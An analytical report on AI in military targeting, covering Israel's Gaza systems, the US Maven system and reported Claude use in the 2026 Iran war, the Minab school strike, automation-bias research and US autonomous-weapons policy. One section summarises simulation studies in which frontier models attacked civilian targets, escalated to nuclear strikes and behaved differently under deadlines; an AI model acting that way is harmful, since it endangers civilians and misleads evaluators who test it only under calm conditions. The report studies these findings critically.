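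The limits reported in Gaza were much higher than that. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the IDF allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, where previously it had allowed none. They said it approved more than 100 on several occasions for a battalion or brigade commander. The officers also said that the IDF preferred unguided bombs for junior militants because precision bombs were expensive and in short supply. The IDF replied that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that aircraft computers calculate where to release the others.

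One officer told +972 Magazine that every target file includes an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. Under a general limit of "Collateral Damage 5", the officer said, officers may act on every file with an estimate of five or fewer. Raising the limit makes many existing files available for strikes at once, and the software keeps adding files for the homes of junior militants.

The IDF says that it assesses each strike individually and never approves strikes by category. A general limit would be compatible with this if officers still judged whether each strike below it was proportionate. If they treated the limit as permission, they skipped that judgement. Their judgements should also have varied with the target, and one of Abraham's sources was surprised that the IDF would bomb a house to kill a soldier of such low importance.

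The estimates can also be wrong. Human Rights Watch describes a system that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used the location of more than a million phones to estimate how much of the population had left each one. Officers used it to decide what kinds of attack and weapon were acceptable in an area. But Israel had cut Gaza's electricity, so the system would miss families that couldn't charge their phones. Abraham also reports that automated software miscounted the civilians in individual homes.

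### Other AI tools

Israel has also used AI to plan attacks, find individual commanders and process intercepted conversations. Fire Factory, which the IDF first used in combat in 2021, analyses data to plan airstrikes quickly, according to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean research institute. In October 2023, after people had chosen the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari as a target, the IDF used an AI audio tool to locate him from intercepted calls. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* says that the airstrike on 31 October killed him and about 50 other militants.

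Unit 8200 has also been building a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and training it on millions of Arabic conversations the unit intercepted in the occupied territories. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* warns that the model could speed up incrimination and arrests, but doesn't link it to airstrikes. A critic quoted in The Jerusalem Post calls such a model "a guessing machine" whose guesses could incriminate people. The IDF told the newspaper it could not discuss specific methods. Foreign suppliers have also come under scrutiny, and Microsoft has withdrawn services from an Israeli unit.

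By the 2026 war with Iran, the IDF had connected far more of its forces to shared data. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands its Matzpen software unit, says in Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* that headquarters, pilots, ships and soldiers in the field now all use the same system and data.

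## How did the United States use AI in its 2026 war with Iran?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The American forces prepared strikes at this pace with the Maven Smart System, a targeting system that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Like the IDF in Gaza, the US military says people made the final decisions. On the first day, however, American missiles hit a primary school that the military's records still listed as a military site.

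### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, analysts used to consult several systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts the information on one map, and can combine drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data.

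Suppose a drone films a missile launcher on a road. The Pentagon's public demonstrations and accounts of army exercises suggest that the launcher would go through roughly these steps:

1. A computer-vision program recognises the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on the screen.
2. An analyst checks the label against the picture and other data.
3. Staff decide whether the launcher is a lawful target and how urgent it is.
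4. Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A user picks one and sends the request up the chain of command for approval. The order then goes to the crew that will fire.
6. Analysts watch the result through drones or satellites and store their damage assessment in Maven.

A fixed site such as a naval base can skip the first step and enter Maven as a record, with coordinates and a description that analysts may have written years earlier. If the description is wrong, Maven can rank the site, match it to a missile and pass it on for approval even when the software works as designed.

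Maven's users can also ask a frontier model questions or have it summarise documents. CSIS reports that this model has so far been Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can also look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help develop courses of action.

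An unnamed official at the agency claimed that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS does not describe a measurement behind either number.

### The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had refined Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco wrote that the corps matched the performance of the team that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, a team that many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the earlier team had more than 2,000 staff.

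Some of this saving is easy to believe. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 staff, the 2,000 people did about as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. Cukor has an interest in making the old methods look wasteful, but software that gathers data automatically would plausibly save a great deal of work.

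The comparison leaves out several things that matter in a war:

- Accuracy: the study does not explain what "performance" means and gives no error rate for either team. Soldiers told the researchers that one recognition program had worked less well when the weather changed.
- Conditions: the exercises ran from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. The 2003 team worked against a real enemy in a country full of civilians.
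- People outside the cell: at least 21 companies helped to develop Maven, and other staff gather intelligence and maintain target lists. It is unclear how many people in comparable jobs the figure of 2,000 includes.
- Other technology: satellites, drones and communications also improved in the two decades between the war and the exercises.

Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and visited one exercise to learn how the army developed the software. Their study is reasonable evidence that a small team can process targets quickly, but it can't show that a small team chooses targets as well as a large one.

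Army leaders want to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to attack or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but cites no accuracy figures. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of the US military's early use of AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the military introduced it, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the AI was responsible.

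### The number and pace of strikes

The first day of the war was by far the busiest, judging by the totals that officials and journalists have published.

| Time | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | About 330 |
| 11 March | More than 5,500 | About 500 |
| One month | 13,000 | About 400–440 |

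Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the first figure, UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* gives the second, and DefenseScoop gives the third. The last is from O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), which describes a joint campaign, so that figure may include Israeli strikes. The average over the whole month was about 430 to 460 a day, close to Israel's 429 a day in the first five weeks in Gaza.

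Pentagon officials said that Maven helped identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Central Command also gave its total on 5 March as "more than 2,000", so the officials were apparently crediting Maven with a part in nearly every early strike.

How much Maven increased the pace is harder to establish. CSIS says 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier number. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening attack as nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003. CSIS may have used a different measure, but by Cooper's comparison the 2003 attack was more than half as large, and it was carried out without Maven. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within reach.

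Central Command had also compiled much of its target list over decades before the war, according to former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). For fixed sites, Maven therefore probably did more to sort targets and assign weapons than to find new targets. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted the list, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

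### What the military confirmed and what unnamed sources reported

Central Command has confirmed that it used AI. In a video on 11 March, Cooper said that "advanced AI tools" helped his forces sift through data in seconds and shortened some processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI first screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification and harder analysis, according to Jewish World Review. In April, Cooper said again that his teams used AI every day, according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* in The Morung Express.

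These statements describe a division of labour, but not how long people spent on each target or how often they rejected one.

The reports about Claude depend mainly on unnamed sources. People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said that the military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles before the strikes, according to The Soufan Center (2026). Hours before the strikes, the Trump administration had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over usage restrictions. Continuing to use Claude did not necessarily break the president's order, because he had given agencies six months to stop. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had depended on a single AI supplier and could not easily connect another company's model to its classified systems.

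Accounts of Claude's exact job differ:

- The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with Maven, reported that the system helped to find and prioritise targets. The Decoder adds that, by the Post's account, it suggested hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates. This describes Maven as a whole, which also includes computer vision and other software.
- Air Force Times attributes more to Claude itself, including ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes.
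- Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises relevant documents. He writes that language models are still far from being able to make targeting decisions.

There is strong evidence that the military used Claude inside Maven during the war, since several news organisations reported it and their reports fit what CSIS found about the software. The evidence that Claude ranked or proposed targets is weaker, because journalists often credit Claude with the output of the whole system. The Pentagon had not explained how it used the model by 5 March, when George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) appeared.

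The American military had reportedly already used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, mentions the reports, and CSIS notes that the military used Claude through a Palantir system that the reports did not identify. Neither explains what Claude did. It might have summarised intelligence before the raid or helped plan it, but neither account indicates that it controlled a weapon or selected a target.

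### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation republished in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). President Donald Trump suggested that Iran was to blame. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't possess.

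The mistake began years before the war. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

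In March a preliminary military investigation found that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources later told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

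NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing The New York Times, reports that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls and playground had appeared. Either the images were older or not detailed enough to reveal the school, or the staff overlooked it.

Bloomberg's account of AI's role comes from unnamed officials who took part in the full Pentagon investigation. They said staff entered the site into Maven with its incorrect classification, and the site then appeared as a recommended target for the first day. Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding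 errors in that data, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders among the people who reviewed the target, and reports that confidence in its classification stayed high throughout. The reviewers checked whether a Revolutionary Guard facility was a suitable target, but nobody established whether the site was still a Guard facility.

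Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list. He argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because a program could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school online. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) instead emphasises the danger that AI amplifies existing failures, even when it doesn't create the faulty intelligence. Both arguments fit the evidence. Maven did not produce the wrong classification, but it helped staff act on it quickly, and some of them wrongly assumed it was checking the data. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg it had already caught some anomalies.

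The wrong classification had gone uncorrected through years of slower work, which is evidence against speed being the only cause. But staff had less reason to examine the site closely before anyone planned to attack it. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and a rushed campaign could have led them to miss the error at that stage.

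Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, another possible safeguard, by roughly 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school site. Current and former officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said the earlier programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. For this strike, however, Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

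In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. By late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

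No published evidence shows that a computer-vision program mistook the school for a base or that any software decided to attack it. It is still unknown whether Maven's ranking moved the school onto the first-day list and whether Claude processed any document about the site. The records of what Maven displayed and what each reviewer opened could answer these questions.

### One-way attack drones

The United States also used one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves in the attack, on the first day. Central Command said its Task Force Scorpion Strike had used such drones in combat for the first time, in a statement quoted by Task & Purpose. The drone, called LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), is an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136 and costs about $35,000. The navy first launched one from a ship in December 2025, according to Army Recognition.

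In July Central Command said it had used one-way drones in the air and at sea. The February statement shows that the aerial drones had first been used months earlier, though the headline of Prentis (2026), in *The American Shahed*, calls the use announced in July the first US attack on Iran with one-way drones. In August the command announced a successor unit, Task Force Falcon Strike, that would add underwater drones and invite other countries to take part (Bernard (2026), in *US military launches multi-country, kamikaze drone force*).

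It is unclear how autonomous LUCAS was in these attacks. Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) calls it "largely autonomous" but doesn't specify which steps it performs on its own. LUCAS could have hit the fixed sites on Central Command's list just by flying to stored coordinates, as the basic Shahed does. If it can also search an area and choose a target after launch, it would be an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition. None of these accounts of the war describes it doing so.

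## Can human approval catch the machine's errors?

A person can catch a machine's error before an attack only if they can discover it and have the power to stop the attack. That requires four things:

- Time to examine the evidence behind a recommendation. One Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked.
- Independent information, meaning evidence that doesn't come from the same source as the recommendation. The reviewers of the Minab target trusted the outdated record that had put the school on the list.
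- Understanding of how the system fails. A pilot who knows that the software mistakes tractors for tanks in fog will look harder at a "tank" on a foggy day.
- Authority to refuse without suffering for it. A former member of Israel's targeting division said that staff felt judged by the number of targets they produced.

Even with an hour to read carefully, a reviewer won't find an error that every document repeats. A reviewer who does notice a problem can't prevent the strike if superiors ignore objections.

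Even a reviewer who has all four can misjudge the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An analyst might approve a target that the software labels a "rocket launcher" even though the picture shows a crane. The bias can also lead an operator to overlook a threat because the software raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

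*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that consistently accurate software makes automation bias more likely. A reviewer soon learns to check software that is wrong once in ten suggestions. If it is wrong once in a thousand, the reviewer may find no errors for weeks and stop checking.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which a journal published in 2024. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Either a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered advice, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

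In practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing. After receiving advice, they changed their answer 23% of the time. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experienced people judge it better. But these rates include switches to the right answer, so the lower rate among the most experienced people could also mean that they rejected more good advice.

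In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The figures on AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
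| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for other differences) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. Their training may explain this, but the public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely used, so the two groups also differed in their exposure to AI.

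The figures in the last row probably overstate algorithm aversion. The paper counts advice as followed only if a participant switched to it. It describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it analyses 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number in which cadets should have received any AI advice. The analysis may therefore include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If it does, a cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected good advice.

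However, cadets were more willing to change their minds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate, since the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a copy of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed this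 difference. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), which also describes the study, reports no evidence of automation bias.

These results contradict the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But a cautious reviewer may reject good recommendations and still accept a bad one. An experiment also can't reproduce the pressure on an officer who has a long list of targets and superiors who want more strikes, so the officers' accounts from Gaza could be accurate even if most soldiers distrust software under calmer conditions.

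*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of labels like those that vision software puts on a screen. Officer cadets in Australia guarded their colleagues with a simulated remote-controlled gun. They were supposed to shoot a person who produced a weapon, but not one who produced a camera or phone. Some video clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. Fifty-four cadets watched clear footage, and another 27 watched a darker, blurred version. The labels had no significant effect in either group, though with so few participants the study could have missed a modest one.

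The cadets made serious mistakes of their own. The published coefficients imply that in one set of clear clips they shot a person holding a camera roughly 65 to 75% of the time, even when the software's label was correct.

These cadets could all look at the person on the screen and form their own opinion. A drone pilot with a clear picture can do the same, but an analyst who receives only a name and a score cannot.

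### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators have examined one case involving Patriot, an American air-defence system, in unusual detail. Patriot's computers track flying objects, classify them and display the results as icons on the crew's screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends coded signals prompting aircraft to identify themselves as friendly.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later another battery locked onto an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. In early April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that US Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile.

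Several people at three sites therefore agreed on the wrong answer. Their agreement provided little protection if they all relied on the same kind of radar and software, because the same error could appear on every screen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two fatal shootdowns partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft. They add that the Army's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

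The crews had reasons to trust the machine. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success", and a crew that hesitated could have let a real missile through. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's later work on keeping Patriot operators vigilant. The introduction to his *Patriot Wars* describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

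The case shows that trained operators can accept a machine's deadly error in combat, but not that automation bias was the main cause. It is weaker evidence about strikes on fixed sites, where reviewers may have days instead of seconds. Confusing aircraft with missiles remains a danger. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

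### Tests of frontier models on military decisions

Targeting systems now include frontier models, whose errors are harder to predict than those of a program that only classifies aircraft. Researchers have tested such models by letting them make decisions in simulated wars.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for countries in conflict and chose actions over several turns. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The average casualty value that the study assigned to the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

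*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios taken from wars since 1945. It found severe gaps in their abilities, and the leading closed models consistently did better than models that anyone can download. An army's choice of model therefore affects how often its software errs and what kinds of errors it makes.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack, but no model ever gave in or withdrew. When one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or a strike, the other reduced its violence only 25% of the time.

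GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether it faced a deadline. It was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no time limit, but under a deadline it became willing to launch nuclear attacks and won 75% of its games. A buyer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne's games have no correct answers, so they measure how models behave, not how often they are wrong.

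These simulations are good evidence that general-purpose models don't reliably follow the law of war when choosing actions by themselves, but weak evidence about real operations. Drinkall used publicly available models and doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Payne's models played assigned characters, one of them a risk-taker, and the game sometimes replaced their choice with a more aggressive one. Neither study had a human reviewer who could reject the model's choice.

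The simulations also don't test summarising documents, which is most probably what Claude did in the Iran war. A more relevant test would hide a fact, such as a new playground at a supposed military base, in a stack of intelligence reports. Researchers could then measure how often the model's summary omits the playground and how often analysts notice the omission.

### The case that a brief approval is control in name only

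Critics argue that someone who approves targets at a machine's pace only appears to be in control. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American campaign group ARI, says that automation bias, short decision times and machine speed turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". It describes this as systematic, but the experiments don't support such a general claim about automation bias, since most participants resisted wrong advice.

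Even for a sceptical reviewer with no bias towards approval, 20 seconds is too short to find the evidence that would justify a refusal.

Software can also make errors that an analyst can't detect from the screen, however carefully they look. War on the Rocks (2026) calls one of these the "triage trap". Suppose three buildings could plausibly be the source of a rocket attack. If the software shows all three and ranks the wrong one first, the analyst can still choose another. If it shows only the wrong one, the analyst can approve or reject it but doesn't know the others were candidates. More training against automation bias wouldn't help, but displaying the candidates the software discarded might.

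The number of mistakes that get past reviewers also depends on how many targets the system proposes. Suppose that 10% of its proposals are wrong and careful reviewers catch 80% of those. They would miss two wrong targets in every 100 proposals, which is two a year if the system makes 100 proposals a year, but about one a day if it makes 50 a day. If haste reduces the share that reviewers catch to 20%, they would miss about four a day at that higher rate.

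Shereshevsky considers scale a more serious danger than automation bias, even if every target is lawful. The law permits armies to attack military targets but doesn't oblige them to attack every one, and in the past armies often couldn't find them all. If software removes that limit, an army can cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. Human approval doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer has no error to catch. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and says it is an open question whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

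### People's errors and control before the attack

Defenders of these systems reply that critics compare them with an idealized human. People get tired, panic and misread what they see. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Deferring more to the computer would have saved the passengers. The Australian cadets who shot people holding cameras show that similar mistakes can happen without combat stress.

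A machine may also distinguish military targets from civilians better than people can, which Shereshevsky considers plausible in theory. But "precision" can mean either identifying the right target or hitting the chosen coordinates. A missile can hit exactly the coordinates that staff entered even when they belong to a school, as apparently happened at Minab. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) warns that phrases such as "precision targeting" make violence seem more acceptable. To support the claim that a machine identifies targets better than human analysts, an army would have to publish how often each misidentifies them under the same conditions.

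People can also exercise control well before the final approval. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* cites an Army manual that describes targeting as a repeated process in which commanders approve targets and decide how much risk to accept. A commander could, for instance, allow interceptors to attack for the next hour, but only against objects above a certain speed in airspace closed to friendly aircraft. That is arguably better control than asking an operator to approve each shot within two seconds. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is broad enough to include this kind of control.

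Setting limits on the weapon works only if they reliably exclude the people and objects that the army must not attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* cites Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, who argued after the Tornado shootdown that Patriot crews needed much stricter rules if the system couldn't tell planes from missiles. But a rule against shooting at aircraft would not have saved the F/A-18 pilot, because the operators thought they were shooting at a missile. A limit on where or when the battery could fire wouldn't have depended on that identification. In a city, limits on area and time help less, since civilians and soldiers may be on the same street at the same hour.

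### Who is responsible when a person approves a machine's mistake

Suppose software wrongly matches a civilian to a militant, an analyst approves the match, and a commander orders a strike on the civilian's home. The analyst says the software rated the match as strong. The commander says the analyst had checked it. The developer says users were supposed to verify every result. Scholars call this a responsibility gap, because so many people and programs contributed to the decision that it is unclear whom to blame.

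Global Security Review argues that there is no gap in responsibility, because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. This argument rightly prevents an officer from blaming a computer, but it doesn't specify how much checking the officer should have done. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says that Australian targeting doctrine doesn't yet explain what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation. It may be reasonable for a soldier to trust a system that has been right hundreds of times, but less so if the soldier knows that it performs badly in cases like the one at hand.

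The Australian Army Research Centre describes an opposing concern that soldiers who can blame their tools have less reason to prevent mistakes. It also mentions "moral deskilling", the idea that people who leave difficult judgements to software may gradually lose the ability to make them.

Punishing only the person who gave final approval would be unfair if that person had no real chance to find the error. Kahn and colleagues note that when staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because they are following army procedures, senior leaders are at fault rather than the operator. By the same reasoning, a commander is at fault for demanding more targets than the staff can check, and a developer for hiding a known weakness. In the Minab case, the fault would extend to whoever kept the outdated record and to the officials who reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence.

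To tell a careless approval from a reasonable one based on bad information, investigators need records of what the software displayed, how long each reviewer looked at it and whether anyone objected.

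## What do US policy and international law require?

The American military may build and use weapons that select their own targets, but most of these weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials at two stages. No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the states in UN talks on these weapons gave themselves two more years to draft rules and left open whether the rules will be binding.

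### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles, and munitions that an operator guides by hand. An FPV drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable until impact would probably fall under the last exclusion, since the directive gives wire-guided munitions as an example.

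Every weapon under the directive has to go through realistic tests and a legal review. An autonomous weapon system also needs a senior review, with four exemptions:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles.
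- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by disabling its electronics.

The exemption for defending bases would let an interceptor system at an American air base choose which incoming drones to destroy without a senior review, as long as an operator could stop it in time.

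All other autonomous weapons go through the senior review twice, and each of the three officials has to agree.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
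| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
| Reliability | Test plans are in place | Testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Correcting errors | The design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target | Developers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and someone monitors it for new problems |
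| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Formal development begins only after engineers have settled a preliminary design, so early research needs no senior approval. "Fielding" means operational use, not tests or exercises.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. The directive doesn't specify how large a change has to be, which is a problem for software that developers retrain often. Retraining a drone on new pictures of camouflaged tanks might only help it recognize them better, or it might make the drone attack vehicles it previously ignored.

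Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular system. The directive also does not contain the phrase "human in the loop." A weapon that has passed both reviews may attack without a person approving each target.

### Two drones under the directive

On some first-person-view (FPV) drones used in Ukraine, the pilot marks a target, such as a truck, and software flies the final approach. A similar American drone would need no senior review because it is semi-autonomous, but the military service buying it would still have to test it, review its legality and train the pilots.

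The directive also requires designers to make a weapon stop or get further input from its operator if it can't complete an attack as the operator intended. A drone that loses sight of its target after its radio link has failed can't get input, so it should break off the attack.

If the weapon instead hit the next truck it recognised, it would still count as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on which targets the weapon is *intended* to attack. The directive would treat the mistake as an unintended engagement. It requires designers to reduce such mistakes to an acceptable level but not to eliminate them.

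Suppose the unit wants to send a drone to a stretch of road with instructions to attack any military truck it finds. The drone is an autonomous weapon system because it picks the individual trucks. No exemption applies, because it attacks rather than defends and uses lethal force, so it needs both senior reviews. Adding a supervisor who can stop the attack wouldn't change this.

The reviewers would ask how the drone stays within the area and time the commander has set, and how its design limits the danger to civilian trucks. They could approve the drone if the answers satisfied them. The commander would then exercise judgment by choosing the road, the hours and the type of target, and nobody would have to confirm individual trucks. Approval for an empty desert road might not cover a city street, because a substantially different environment requires a new review.

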